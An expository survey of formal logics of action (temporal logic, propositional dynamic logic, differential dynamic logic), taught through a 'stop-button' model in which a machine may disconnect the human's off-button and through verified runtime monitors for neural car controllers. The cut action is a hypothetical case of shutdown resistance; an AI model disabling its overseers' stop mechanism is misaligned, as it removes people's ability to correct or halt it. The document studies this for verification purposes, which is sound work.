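# Formal Logics for Reasoning About Agents and Their Environments

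## States, actions and the stop-button example

The logic of action uses formal languages to study agents and what they do. An agent, in this literature, is anything with more than one move open to it, such as a person, a robot, a computer program or a committee. The environment is everything else that the outcome depends on, which usually includes other agents. Logicians and computer scientists have built a family of these languages. Depending on the language, a formula can mean that an action always leads to some result, or that an agent can bring the result about, knows that it will come, or has a duty to prevent it. In all of them, an exact description of the situation determines whether a formula is true or false.

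Engineers use these languages to write specifications, which are formulas that a system has to satisfy, and to check the system against them by computer. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on software agents that run on large language models. They report that temporal logic, the logic of "next", "eventually" and "always", dominates the work on specifying what such agents may do. A typical requirement is that authentication come before data access. Philosophers use the same languages to distinguish claims that ordinary English can express in the same words. For example, "The operator could have stopped the machine" may mean that pressing the button would have worked, or that the operator also had enough information to press it at the right moment, a difference that would matter to a court.

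The logic of action grew out of both philosophy and computer science. Georg Henrik von Wright, Stig Kanger and a few other philosophers began to treat action with symbolic logic around the middle of the twentieth century. Brian Chellas gave the first clearly semantic account in 1969, and Nuel Belnap and many collaborators then developed the theory of "seeing to it that", or stit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009) traces this history. Computer scientists wanted to prove programs correct, and Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed methods for doing so in the late 1960s. In 1976 Vaughan Pratt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recast Hoare's calculus as a modal logic, an idea suggested by students on one of his courses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Dynamic Logic* recounts. The two traditions still differ in what they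 express in their formulas. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018), in *Action theories*, illustrate the difference with "I bring it about that the computer is on", where philosophers state only the result, and the same sentence with "by pushing the power button" added, where computer scientists also state the means. The gap has narrowed since 1980, when Krister Segerberg proposed that programs might be read more generally as the actions of some agent. Friedrichsdorf (1998), in *Dynamic logics*, credits this proposal with opening Pratt's systems to the theory of human action.

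### The stop-button model

Evaluating a formula requires something it can be true of. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) defines a system, in a way that works for most of these logics, as a set of states, a relation between each state and its possible successors, and a starting state. Pnueli pointed out that this definition is not specific to software and fits a program that drives a robot, or even a biological system, provided that the system changes in discrete steps.

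A state is a complete description, within the model, of the agent and its environment at one moment. *Semantical Considerations on Floyd-Hoare Logic* (Pratt, 1976) defines a state as an assignment of a value to every symbol in the language, and a program as a set of pairs of states. The first state in each pair is one in which the program can start, and the second is one in which it can then finish. A model is a set of states, the moves between them (transitions), and a record of which basic statements are true in each state.

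The stop-button model is small enough to keep in one's head. A machine m is carrying out a task, and a human h has a button that stops it. Each state of the model combines a task with a mode. The task is either harmless or harmful, and it never changes. The mode is one of the following:

- live: the machine is running and the button works;
- dead: the machine is running and the button no longer does anything;
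- off: the machine has stopped.

Two tasks and three modes give six states. In the *live* mode, the machine and the human choose simultaneously, so neither can react to the other's choice. The machine chooses between *work* (get on with the task) and *cut* (disconnect the button). The human chooses between *wait* and *press*.

| Mode now | m's choice | h's choice | Mode next |
|---|---|---|---|
| live | work | wait | live |
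| live | work | press | off |
| live | cut | wait | dead |
| live | cut | press | off |
| dead | any | any | dead |
| off | any | any | off |

The human h sees the mode but not the task, while the machine m sees both. So m can tell all six states apart, but h cannot tell a live machine with a harmful task from one with a harmless task.

The row for cut and press covers the case where the machine cuts the button at the same moment the human presses it. The press still takes effect, so the button always works in mode live. Someone who thought the machine was faster would write "dead" in that row, and then the human could not count on the button at all. Once the mode is off, the state does not record whether the machine was working or cutting when the human pressed.

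Whoever builds the model decides how much to record, but there is a test for whether an extra detail matters. Suppose each state also contained a counter of the steps so far. The six states would become infinitely many, but each new state would satisfy the same formulas as the old state it came from, as long as no basic statement mentioned the counter. The two models are bisimilar, which means that their states can be matched so that matched states agree on the basic statements and every move from one has a counterpart from the other, leading again to matched states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* states the general result that matched states satisfy exactly the same modal formulas. Leaving out the task, however, would shrink the model to three states and remove the human's ignorance, since the task is the one thing h cannot see.

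### Modal operators and possible worlds

In the state where the task is harmful and the mode is live, "the task is harmful" and "the button works" are both true. When we put "after the human presses" in front of each, the first sentence stays true and the second becomes false. So the truth of the longer sentence depends on more than whether the shorter one is true now. The truth tables of elementary logic are enough for "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), but not for "after the human presses", because evaluating it requires looking at a different state.

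A modal operator is a symbol that turns a statement into one about other states. In the strict sense, modal logic is the study of "necessarily" and "possibly". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* also gives a broader sense, now common, that includes belief, tense and obligation.

Possible-worlds semantics is the standard way to give such operators meaning. It starts from the idea, found in Leibniz and earlier in the Jesuit thinker Luis Molina, that a statement is necessary if it is true in all possible worlds. In the 1950s Kanger, Jaakko Hintikka, Saul Kripke and Richard Montague added a parameter that gives each world its own range of accessible worlds, so that "necessarily" covers only those. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this immensely increased the reach of modal logic. A "world" can be something modest, such as a stage of a process or a situation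 that an agent has not ruled out.

Write M, s ⊨ φ for "φ is true in state s of model M", and let R be the accessibility relation. There are then two basic kinds of operator:

- "in every accessible state, φ" is true in s if M, t ⊨ φ for every state t such that s R t;
- "in some accessible state, φ" is true in s if M, t ⊨ φ for at least one state t such that s R t.

Either operator can be defined in terms of the other, because φ is true in some accessible state exactly when it is not the case that φ is false in every accessible state.

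The operator's meaning depends on R. If R relates s to the states in which an action can end, the "every" operator means "after the action". If R relates s to the states that an agent cannot distinguish from s, the same clause gives a notion of knowledge. In the stop-button model, the human facing a live machine with a harmful task does not know that the task is harmful, because a state with a harmless task is also accessible. When the operator expresses agency, the accessible alternatives are the courses of events that the agent's present choice leaves open.

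Operators of the "every" kind all obey the law that if φ → ψ and φ are both true in every accessible state, then so is ψ. The ability to ensure a result does not obey this law, because its definition has a "some" followed by an "every": an agent can ensure φ if it has some choice that makes φ true whatever the others choose. The agent may have one choice that ensures φ → ψ and another that ensures φ, but no single choice that ensures both.

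### Time: X, F and G

The philosopher Arthur Prior introduced tense operators in the 1950s, largely to think about free will and whether statements about the future are already true. Pnueli applied them to programs in 1977. Earlier proof methods suited programs that read an input, compute and halt, but an operating system should never halt, and we want to know how it behaves as it runs.

The operators describe histories. A history is an unending sequence of states in which each state follows from the one before by a transition. At a given point of a history,

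- Xφ is true if φ is true in the next state;
- Fφ is true if φ is true in some state from now on;
- Gφ is true if φ is true in every state from now on.

F means "in some state" and G means "in every state", over the same states, so Fφ is equivalent to ¬G¬φ. Here are three histories of the stop-button model that start in mode live, with the truth values of three formulas at the start of each.

| Modes | What happens | X dead | F off | G live |
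|---|---|---|---|---|
| live, live, live, … | m always works, h always waits | false | false | true |
| live, live, off, off, … | m works and h waits, then h presses | false | true | false |
| live, dead, dead, … | m cuts while h waits | true | false | false |

"From now on" includes the present moment, as is usual in computer science. Prior's F and G covered only later moments, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) sets out both versions. The choice can change whether a formula is true. If the human presses the button at the first step, the modes run live, off, off and so on, so F live is true at the start under the computer science convention but false under Prior's.

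According to Pnueli, most requirements on programs are of two kinds. An invariance requirement, written here as Gφ, is that φ holds throughout the run. For example, two processes must never both be in a section of code that only one may use at a time. An eventuality requirement, written here as G(φ → Fψ), is that whenever φ holds, ψ eventually holds. For example, an operating system must eventually grant every request. A designer of the stop-button machine might require G(harmful → F off). If the task is harmful, only the second of the three histories in the table satisfies this formula.

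The formulas in the table have a truth value on a history, but many histories are possible from a live state, which raises the question of whether F off is true in the live state itself. Prior considered two answers, using a picture of time as a tree that Kripke had suggested in a letter in 1958. On the first, named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, the question is incomplete until one specifies a history. On the second, named after Charles Sanders Peirce, a statement about the future is true only if it holds on every history from the current state. Prior preferred the second, which has an odd consequence in the stop-button model if X is read the same way. In mode live, "the machine will be off at the next step" is false because the human may wait, and "the machine will not be off at the next step" is also false because the human may press the button.

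Computer scientists kept both ideas. The computation tree logics CTL and CTL* have explicit, separate operators for "on every history" and "on some history". CTL requires one of these directly in front of each temporal operator, while CTL* allows freer combinations. Logics of ability use a range of histories in between, those that remain possible once certain agents have settled how they will act.

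### True in a state, true throughout a model, valid

It is easy to mistake a statement that is true in one state for one that is true throughout the model, and to mistake that in turn for a law of logic. The stop-button model has an example of each kind of statement.

The formula harmful ∧ live is true in one of the six states and false in the other five. The formula dead → X dead is true throughout the model, since in every history from every state, a button that is dead now is dead at the next step. This depends entirely on the transition table. If the human could have the button repaired, the table would have a row from dead to live, and the formula would no longer be true throughout the model. By contrast, G dead → X dead is valid, which means that it is true in every state of every model in which time runs in steps without end. It is valid because G dead requires the button to be dead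 now and at every later step, including the next one.

Model checking, which means computing whether a given formula is true in a given model, is enough for the first two. Validity concerns all models at once and calls for a proof, or for an algorithm that decides the question for the logic as a whole. In practice people combine the two kinds of fact. One valid formula of temporal logic is an induction principle:

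φ ∧ G(φ → Xφ) → Gφ

The induction principle means that if φ is true now, and whenever φ holds at one step from now on it also holds at the next, then φ stays true forever. Let φ be "off". The table has no transition out of mode off, so off → X off is true throughout the stop-button model, and so is G(off → X off). The principle then gives off → G off. Checking single steps is therefore enough to show that once the machine has stopped, it never runs again.

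The proof still applies to the real machine only if the table describes that machine correctly. The induction principle is a rule of logic, but the proof also assumes that nobody can switch the machine back on, and it does not establish that assumption. An engineer who reads "we have proved that off → G off" should ask whether the real machine has a restart switch.

### Questions about the human and the machine

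The transition table specifies the possible transitions from every state. Several natural questions about it still have no exact meaning, because the table does not define "can", "made" or "knows".

- *Can the human stop the machine?* In mode live, pressing leads to off whichever choice the machine makes. In mode dead, nothing the human does has any effect. An exact version of the question needs an operator for what an agent can ensure against all choices of the others, as in coalition logic and alternating-time temporal logic.
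- *Can the human keep that power?* Being able to stop the machine now is one thing, and still being able to at the next step is another. A human who waits gives the machine an opportunity to cut the button, and a human who presses has used the power up.
- *Who made the button dead?* The obvious culprit is the machine, which chose to cut. But the mode would have been off had the human pressed at that moment, so the machine's choice did not guarantee the outcome by itself. Stit logic has definitions of agency that can be tested on exactly this case.
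- *Does the human know when to press?* Pressing is right if the task is harmful and wasteful if it is harmless, and the two live states look the same to the human.

The first two questions concern what an agent could do, and the third concerns what an agent did. Herzig and colleagues use this distinction to sort the logics of action. Coalition logic and alternating-time temporal logic deal only with potential action, while stit logic also deals with actual action. In every logic they present that covers both, an agent who does something is able to do it. The converse is not a law in any of them, and it should not be, since a human who can press the button may wait instead.

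Most of these questions involve more than one notion. Keeping a power involves ability and time, and knowing when to press involves knowledge, action and harm. The logician Dana Scott complained in 1970 that one of the biggest mistakes in modal logic was concentrating on systems with just one operator. Scott also wanted operators for historical or physical necessity, "otherwise how can you relate the agent to his environment?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Aspects of Multi-Modal Logic* opens with that remark. In the stop-button model's live mode, for example, the human knows that pressing will stop the machine but does not know that pressing will stop anything harmful. Expressing either fact requires an action operator inside a knowledge operator.

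## What follows from running a program: propositional dynamic logic

The action operators [α]φ and ⟨α⟩φ come from propositional dynamic logic (PDL). [α]φ means that φ is true after every run of the program α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ is true after some run. Michael Fischer and Richard Ladner defined PDL in the late 1970s as a simpler form of Pratt's logic. Basic statements in PDL have no internal structure, so "the button is dead" is a single symbol. A program can be any course of action that has a beginning and an end, including one that no computer carries out.

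PDL formulas contain the programs themselves, whereas in temporal logic the program is part of the model and formulas cannot mention it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this among the main differences between the two approaches. A single PDL formula can therefore compare what follows if the machine cuts the button with what follows if it works.

### Programs and their runs

PDL starts from atomic programs, which have no parts. In the stop-button model, the machine and the human choose simultaneously, so the model's atomic programs are the four joint choices: work+wait, work+press, cut+wait and cut+press. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach, which treats each combination of simultaneous actions as a separate action. In its example, lifting the left side of a table and then the right is different from lifting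 both at once, especially if there is a glass of water on the table.

As in Pratt's logic, every program α is a relation between starting and finishing states, written R(α). For the joint choices, the transition table gives this relation. (Each joint choice changes the state in one jump; differential dynamic logic adds programs for continuous motion.) Larger programs come from four constructions:

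- α;β (sequence) means "do α, then β". It leads from s to t if α leads from s to some state u and β leads from u to t.
- α∪β (choice) means "do α or β". It leads from s to t if either program does.
- α* (repetition) means "do α some finite number of times", possibly zero.
- φ? (test) means "go on if φ is true, otherwise fail". It leads from s to s itself if φ is true in s, and nowhere if φ is false.

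The formula [α]φ is true in s if φ is true in every t such that s R(α) t, and ⟨α⟩φ is short for ¬[α]¬φ. If α has no run from s, [α]φ is vacuously true in s for every φ.

The usual commands of a programming language are abbreviations:

- if φ then α else β = (φ?;α) ∪ (¬φ?;β)
- while φ do α = (φ?;α)*;¬φ?

In the first line, only one of the two tests can succeed, and that determines the choice. In the second line, the repetition may stop after any number of rounds, and the final test discards the runs that stop too early. Herzig and colleagues give the example (¬treeDown?;chop)*;treeDown?, which means chopping until the tree is down.

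Four more names will be useful for the stop-button model:

- work = (work+wait) ∪ (work+press): m works and h does anything;
- cut = (cut+wait) ∪ (cut+press): m cuts and h does anything;
- press = (work+press) ∪ (cut+press): h presses and m does anything;
- any = work ∪ cut: both do anything.

In mode live, [press]off is true. [work]off is false because the human may wait, but ⟨work⟩off is true because the human may press.

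### The axioms

The proof system contains ordinary propositional logic and the law from the previous section for operators of the "every" kind. It also has the necessitation rule, which lets us infer [α]φ once we have proved φ. The remaining axioms describe the four constructions, with ↔ meaning "if and only if".

- **Sequence:** [α;β]φ ↔ [α][β]φ. To guarantee φ after "α, then β" is to guarantee that, once α has finished, every run of β ends with φ.
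- **Choice:** [α∪β]φ ↔ [α]φ ∧ [β]φ. A guarantee about a choice has to hold for both options.
- **Test:** [φ?]ψ ↔ (φ → ψ). A test changes nothing, so ψ is true after it if ψ was true before, or if the test failed.
- **Unrolling:** [α*]φ ↔ φ ∧ [α][α*]φ. φ is true after any number of rounds if it is true now and, after one round, will be true after any number of further rounds.
- **Induction:** φ ∧ [α*](φ → [α]φ) → [α*]φ. Suppose φ is true now, and suppose that wherever repeating α can lead, one more round preserves φ. Then φ is true after any number of rounds.

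The test axiom replaces a test with a plain "if", but this does not work inside a loop. In 1981, Berman and Paterson found a formula, built around a while loop, that has no equivalent without tests.

The induction axiom lets us reason about loops of unknown length. With unrolling alone, we could check φ now, after one round, after two rounds and so on, but each application leaves another [α*]φ to prove. The induction axiom replaces this endless series with a claim about a single round. It is the counterpart for programs of the temporal principle φ ∧ G(φ → Xφ) → Gφ. Some presentations use a rule instead: from φ → [α]φ, infer φ → [α*]φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives the axiom and the rule from each other.

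Segerberg proposed these axioms in 1977, along with a proof that every valid formula of PDL follows from them. Early the next year he found a flaw in the proof. Before he had repaired it, Rohit Parikh published the first correct proof.

### A proof about the button

If the machine always works and never cuts, the button should never go dead, however long this continues and whatever the human does. The formula for this is live → [work*]¬dead, with ¬dead as the invariant.

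1. ¬dead → [work+wait]¬dead. By the transition table, live stays live and off stays off.
2. ¬dead → [work+press]¬dead. By the table, live becomes off and off stays off.
3. ¬dead → [work]¬dead. This follows from 1 and 2 by the choice axiom.
4. [work*](¬dead → [work]¬dead). Line 3 is true throughout the model, so it is true wherever repeated work can lead.
5. ¬dead → [work*]¬dead. This follows from 4 by the induction axiom.
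6. live → [work*]¬dead. A live button is not dead, so 5 applies.

If the machine may also cut, the program becomes "any" and the third line fails, because cut+wait leads from mode live to dead. The same transition shows that [any*]¬dead is false in mode live, since one cut+wait is one round of "any" and so ⟨any*⟩dead is true there. The failed proof alone would not have refuted the claim, because another invariant might have worked.

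Once the button is dead, nobody can ever stop the machine, which in PDL is dead → [any*]¬off. This can be proved by induction with "dead" as the invariant. Every joint choice leaves a dead button dead, so dead → [any*]dead, and a machine in mode dead is not off. The more obvious invariant, ¬off, is too weak, because pressing in mode live leads from a state where ¬off is true to one where it is false. The repetition never reaches mode live from mode dead, but ¬off does not exclude mode live from the induction step.

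Pratt started from Hoare's calculus, in which {φ}α{ψ} means that if φ is true before α runs, ψ is true when α finishes. In PDL this is φ → [α]ψ, and Hoare's rules for combining programs become theorems. By the loop rule, if φ ∧ ψ → [α]φ, then φ → [while ψ do α](φ ∧ ¬ψ). With ¬dead for φ, live for ψ and work for α, line 3 of the proof gives the premise. So when the loop "while live do work" finishes, the button is neither dead nor live, which means the machine is off.

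But the loop may never finish. If the human always waits, the machine works forever, and [α]φ covers only runs that end. If a program can never finish, [α]φ is true for every φ, including contradictions. Computer scientists call this guarantee partial correctness, while total correctness also requires the program to terminate. For a deterministic program, ⟨α⟩φ expresses total correctness, because it means that the only possible run ends with φ true. "While live do work" is not deterministic. In mode live, ⟨while live do work⟩off is true because the human may press, but the machine may also run forever.

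PDL cannot express the possibility of looping forever. In 1982 Robert Streett added the symbol Δ to express it, where Δα is true in a state from which α can be repeated forever. The requirement that the machine eventually stops on every history is then ¬Δ(¬off?;any), which is false in mode live.

### Who makes the choice

The proof that work never leads to a dead button did not depend on when, or whether, the human pressed the button. PDL represents everything the environment might do as possible runs of a nondeterministic program, and [α]φ means that φ holds at the end of every run. Nondeterminism can also reflect what the modeller does not know. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues point out that "turn the computer off" is nondeterministic for a layperson, who finds that it sometimes fails. An expert who knows when it fails can model the same action as deterministic, with an effect that depends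 on the state.

This treatment leaves out how likely each outcome is. If shutting down a computer works nine times out of ten, [shut down]off is false, just as it would be if shutting down hardly ever worked. Some extensions of PDL add probabilities. For example, *Probabilistic Epistemic Dynamic Agentive Logic* (Logan, 2026) presents one for an agent checking whether a program meets its specification.

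A more serious gap for a logic of agents is that ∪ does not record who chooses. The human chooses between the two options in "work", the machine chooses in "press", and both choose in "any". The formula ⟨work⟩off is true in mode live, but the human has to press, so the formula does not mean "the machine can turn itself off by working". Herzig and colleagues accordingly call ⟨α⟩φ a weak notion of ability, meaning that the action might occur and φ could be true afterwards.

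*Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents* (Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling, 2003) describes the agent programming language Golog, whose constructions include sequence, choice (∪), repetition and test, as in PDL. Executing a Golog program means finding a sequence of actions that completes it, so where the program leaves a choice open, the agent's own software looks for an option that works. A Golog agent therefore needs only one good run, whereas the designer of the stop button needs every run to be good because the designer does not control the human.

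One repair is to put the agent's name into the atomic program. Herzig and colleagues present a version of PDL, common in artificial intelligence, whose programs have the form i:α, "agent i does α". This specifies who acts, but ⟨m:work⟩off is still true in mode live for the same reason as before. In the stop-button model we can express the human's power to stop the machine as [press]off, because we defined "press" to leave only the machine's choice open. The person writing the formula has to separate the human's choices from the machine's by hand. Coalition logic makes this separation within the logic, and stit logic has operators that name the agent.

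### What an action leaves unchanged

A transition table is manageable for six states, but for most systems it would be far too long. Ten light bulbs have 1,024 possible states, as Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues note, although flipping one switch changes one bulb. Writing down only what each action changes, for example live → [cut+wait]dead, is shorter but leaves open what stays the same. This formula is also true in models where cutting the button turns a harmless task into a harmful one. To exclude those models, we would have to add ¬harmful → [cut+wait]¬harmful and a similar "frame axiom" for everything else that the action does not change.

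The number of such statements grows quickly. *An Optimal Method for Reasoning about Actions* (van Ditmarsch, Herzig and de Lima, 2008) gives the size of a fully explicit description as 2 × n × m for n actions and m basic statements. The stop-button model has four joint choices and four basic statements (harmful, live, dead and off), so its description needs 32 statements. A robot with a thousand actions and a thousand facts to track would need two million.

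This is the frame problem, which arose from the work of McCarthy and Hayes (1969) in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted a computer program that decides what to do by inferring that a strategy will achieve its goal. Schubert (1990) recounts in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* that they ran into the problem while writing axioms for looking up a number and making a telephone call.

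Many researchers first tried to solve it by assuming that things change as little as possible. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published a small example that defeats this assumption. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots at a person. We expect the person to die. In another course of events, the gun unloads itself during the wait and the person survives. Each contains one departure from the rule that things stay as they are, so minimizing departures gives no reason to prefer the one in which the person dies.

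Raymond Reiter's solution of 1991 instead gives one axiom for each basic statement, a successor state axiom. After an action, a statement P is true if and only if the action made it true, or it was true already and the action did not make it false. The stop-button model needs four of these, where a stands for any of the joint choices:

- [a]harmful ↔ harmful
- [a]live ↔ live ∧ a = work+wait
- [a]dead ↔ dead ∨ (live ∧ a = cut+wait)
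- [a]off ↔ off ∨ (live ∧ (a = work+press ∨ a = cut+press))

These lines contain everything in the transition table, and the first excludes every model in which cutting the button affects the task. They are short because most actions leave most things unchanged. They also depend on the modeller knowing every way a statement can change.

Reiter worked in the situation calculus, a language in which one can quantify over actions, as "a stands for any of the joint choices" does here. PDL has no such quantifier. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues showed how to do without it by translating each action into a set of assignments. An assignment P := φ gives P the truth value that φ had before the action. The joint choices become:

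- work+wait: no assignments;
- cut+wait: dead := dead ∨ live, live := false;
- work+press and cut+press: off := off ∨ live, live := false.

The assignments on a line happen at the same time, so "dead ∨ live" refers to the mode before the cut. A statement that does not appear on a line keeps its value, so the translation needs no frame axioms. The translation covers only systems in which statements keep their values by default, so it would not work for a statement that flips at every step whatever anyone does.

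Successor state axioms also support regression, a method of calculation that removes the action operators from a formula one at a time. *Regression in Modal Logic* (Demolombe, Herzig and Varzinczak, 2003) applies it in a simple modal logic of actions. For example, [cut+wait][work+press]off means that the machine will be off if the human waits during the cut and then presses. By the fourth axiom, [work+press]off is equivalent to off ∨ live, so the formula becomes [cut+wait](off ∨ live). After cut+wait the mode is never live, and it is off only if it was off before. The formula therefore reduces to off, so pressing after the cut makes no difference. In the reverse order, [work+press][cut+wait]off reduces to off ∨ live, so pressing first does stop a live machine.

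Reiter's method assumes that actions are deterministic and have no side effects. The first assumption is not very restrictive, because a nondeterministic action can be written as a choice between deterministic ones. Demolombe and colleagues treat a coin toss as tossHeads ∪ tossTails, and "work" has the same form. Side effects are harder to handle. Killing the button makes "dead" true and also makes "live" false, because a machine is in only one mode at a time. The assignments above list both changes, but in a large system we would rather state the general law once and derive the indirect changes from it. For some laws a mechanical procedure can compute the indirect changes in advance, but as of 2003 Demolombe and colleagues knew of no satisfactory treatment of actions whose effects are both indirect and uncertain.

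### The cost of an answer

Checking a PDL formula in a given finite model is straightforward. A computer works out the relation for each program in the formula, then marks the states where each part of the formula is true. The difficulty is the size of the model, since each additional true-or-false statement can double the number of states.

A formula is satisfiable if it is true in some state of some model, and valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable, so an algorithm for satisfiability also decides validity. PDL has such an algorithm because every satisfiable formula has a model of at most exponential size in the length of the formula, which limits the search. Fischer and Ladner proved that the problem needs exponential time in the worst case, and Pratt found an algorithm that stays within exponential time, so PDL satisfiability is EXPTIME-complete. If the time doubles with each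 added symbol, a formula that is thirty symbols longer takes about a billion times as long. Better programming can make longer formulas practical to check, but it cannot avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

Rybakov and Shkatov proved in *Complexity and expressivity of propositional dynamic logics with finitely many variables* (2018) that the satisfiability problem stays EXPTIME-complete even for formulas whose only basic statements are "true" and "false". Much of the difficulty comes from repetition. *Correctness of an Incremental and Worst-Case Optimal Decision Procedure for Modal Logic* (2012) cites the result that basic modal logic with only an operator for "eventually" is already EXPTIME-hard. Descriptions in Reiter's style, which concern fixed sequences of actions without loops, are easier. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues gave a method that puts satisfiability for these descriptions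 in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Restricting what atomic programs can do also helps. In the variant that *DL-PA and DCL-PC* (2014) analyses, an atomic program can only make one basic statement true or false, and deciding satisfiability takes a polynomial amount of memory.

The worst case is also atypical. As late as 2007, *An On-the-fly Tableau-based Decision Procedure for PDL-Satisfiability* reported that no existing procedure for PDL was satisfactory in both theory and practice. Five years later, *Correctness of an Incremental and Worst-Case Optimal Decision Procedure for Modal Logic* described provers that often decide a formula after building only a small part of the structure required in the worst case.

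PDL can be extended with parallel composition, an operator for running programs side by side. Rybakov and Shkatov list the resulting logic as undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every formula. *Dynamic Logic with Parallel Operator for Verifying Communication Protocols* (2026) nevertheless adds a parallel operator to PDL to check how the parties to a protocol interact. The stop-button model doesn't need one because each of its atomic programs already contains a choice by the machine and a choice by the human.

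## Agents in a physical environment: differential dynamic logic

In the stop-button model, pressing a live button turns the machine off in a single step. Physical machines take longer. A car braking from 30 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared travels another 90 metres before it stops. Whether it hits something on the way depends on distances and speeds, but PDL has only statements that are true or false. Differential dynamic logic (dL), which André Platzer published in 2008, adds real numbers and differential equations to Pratt's dynamic logic.

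A state in dL assigns a real number to every variable, so there are infinitely many states and nobody can write out a transition table. Tests, sequence, choice and repetition work as they do in PDL. The atomic programs are new:

- x := θ gives the variable x the value of the expression θ;
- x := * gives x any real value at all;
- x′ = θ & ψ changes x continuously at the rate θ, for any length of time during which ψ stays true.

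A differential equation has many runs, one for each length of time, so every moment of the motion is the end of some run. The formula [x′ = θ & ψ]φ therefore means that φ is true throughout the motion.

Most safety claims in dL have the form

init → [(ctrl; plant)*]safe

Here "ctrl" is the controller's program and "plant" is the engineers' word for the physical system. The controller sets a control value, the physical system moves for a while, and this repeats any number of times. Engineers usually write "ctrl" as a nondeterministic program, called a control envelope, that permits every choice they can prove safe. One proof then covers every controller that makes only choices the envelope permits.

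### A car that must not reach zero

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) introduces the method with a deliberately unrealistic car. The car is at position p on a line, and its controller can set its velocity v instantly. The controller runs at least once every T seconds and must keep p above 0.

- ctrl: v := *; ?(p + Tv > 0)
- plant: t := 0; {p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T}

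The variable t is a clock, and the condition t ≤ T stops the motion before the controller is overdue. The claim is

T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(ctrl; plant)*]p > 0

Suppose that p = 10 and T = 2. The test requires 10 + 2v > 0, so the controller may choose any velocity above −5. At −5, the car would reach 0 after exactly two seconds. If the controller chooses −4 and next runs two seconds later, the car is then at 2 and the new velocity must be above −1. An initial velocity of −6 would be safe if the controller ran again after one second, but the engineer can assume only that it will run again within two.

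The invariant for the proof is T > 0 ∧ p > 0.

1. The invariant is true at the start, by assumption.
2. Suppose it is true when a round begins. The controller chooses some v with p + Tv > 0, and s seconds later, where 0 ≤ s ≤ T, the car is at p + sv.
3. If v ≥ 0, then p + sv ≥ p > 0.
4. If v < 0, the car is furthest back when s = T, so p + sv ≥ p + Tv > 0.
5. So p stays above 0 throughout the round, and T never changes. By induction, p > 0 after any number of rounds.

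If no velocity could pass the test, the claim would say nothing about a moving car, but v = 0 always passes.

### From the proof to a neural network

The theorem is about the envelope, while the car itself may run a neural network that nobody has proved anything about. Stefan Mitsch and Platzer's method ModelPlex connects the two. It turns "ctrl" into a formula about the values of the variables before and after the controller runs. With v⁺ for the new value of v, and likewise for the other variables, the toy car's formula is

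p⁺ = p ∧ p + Tv⁺ > 0 ∧ t⁺ = 0

The controller has to leave the position unchanged, choose a permitted velocity and reset the clock. If the actual values satisfy the formula, then "ctrl" has a run with exactly that effect, and the safety proof covers it. Checking this requires a little arithmetic and no access to the network's internals.

Prebet and colleagues describe three ways to use the formula. Suppose again that p = 10 and T = 2, and that a network assigns probability 60% to the velocity −6, 30% to −3 and 10% to 0. A runtime monitor with a fallback checks the most probable velocity, −6, rejects it, and switches to a simple backup controller, which might just stop the car. A tool called VeriPhy generates verified code for this. A shield instead removes the forbidden velocities and picks the most probable of the rest, so the car moves at −3. This method, called Justified Speculative Control,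 also works while the network is still learning.

The remaining use is to verify the network before deployment. For the toy car, the verifier has to show that p > 0 → p + Tv⁺ > 0 holds for every position p and the velocity v⁺ that the network outputs there. With T = 2, a network that always outputs −p/4 passes, because p + 2v⁺ is then p/2, while one that always outputs −p fails at every p > 0. A network that passes needs no monitor, which helps where there is no obvious fallback. For realistic vehicles, the condition contains squares and many cases, which ordinary neural-network verifiers can't handle, so Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer built NCubeV, which can. When verification fails, NCubeV can list all the input regions where the network violates the condition.

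### The highway study

The specification for the ABZ'25 case study, a challenge problem for researchers in formal methods, describes a car that a neural network drives along a highway. Prebet and colleagues modelled two cars in a single lane, the controlled car (the "ego car") and another car ahead of or behind it. Both have length L and top speed V, and neither reverses. The other car may switch to any acceleration within its physical limits at any time. The ego car reacts at irregular intervals of at most T seconds, and its braking power varies but never falls below a known minimum.

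"The cars are at least L apart" is too weak to serve as the invariant, because a fast car that is barely L behind a slow one is about to hit it. The invariant has to include stopping distances. Write b for the ego car's guaranteed braking rate and B for the hardest braking of which the other car is capable. When the ego car is behind, the invariant requires

x_e + v_e²/2b + L < x_o + v_o²/2B

where x and v are position and speed, e stands for the ego car and o for the other one. If both cars braked now, the other as hard as possible and the ego car at its guaranteed minimum, they would come to rest more than L apart.

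Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with L = 5, b = 5, B = 9 and T = 1. The other car needs 50 metres to stop and the ego car needs 90. If the ego car does anything other than brake, it must also leave room for the full second before it can react again.

| Ego car's choice | Distance between the cars' positions must exceed |
|---|---|
| brake | 45 m |
| keep its speed | 75 m |
| accelerate at 5 m/s² | 110 m |

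Prebet and colleagues used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, to prove that the cars never collide, however long the trip, if the invariant holds at the start and the controller respects such limits. Car length, braking power and reaction time are symbols in the proof, so the theorem holds for every combination of values that the model allows. A matching theorem covers the case where the ego car is in front and avoids a collision by accelerating.

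The network receives the positions and speeds of up to five cars and scores three actions, which are braking, keeping speed and accelerating. The car takes the action with the highest score. Before verifying anything, the researchers found that the networks supplied with the case study did not match its specification. In the simulator, "brake" lowered a target speed by 5, and a separate controller then moved the car towards the target. If a car at speed 10 had a target of 20, "brake" would lower the target to 15 and the car would still speed up. The researchers therefore trained two new networks whose outputs set the acceleration directly.

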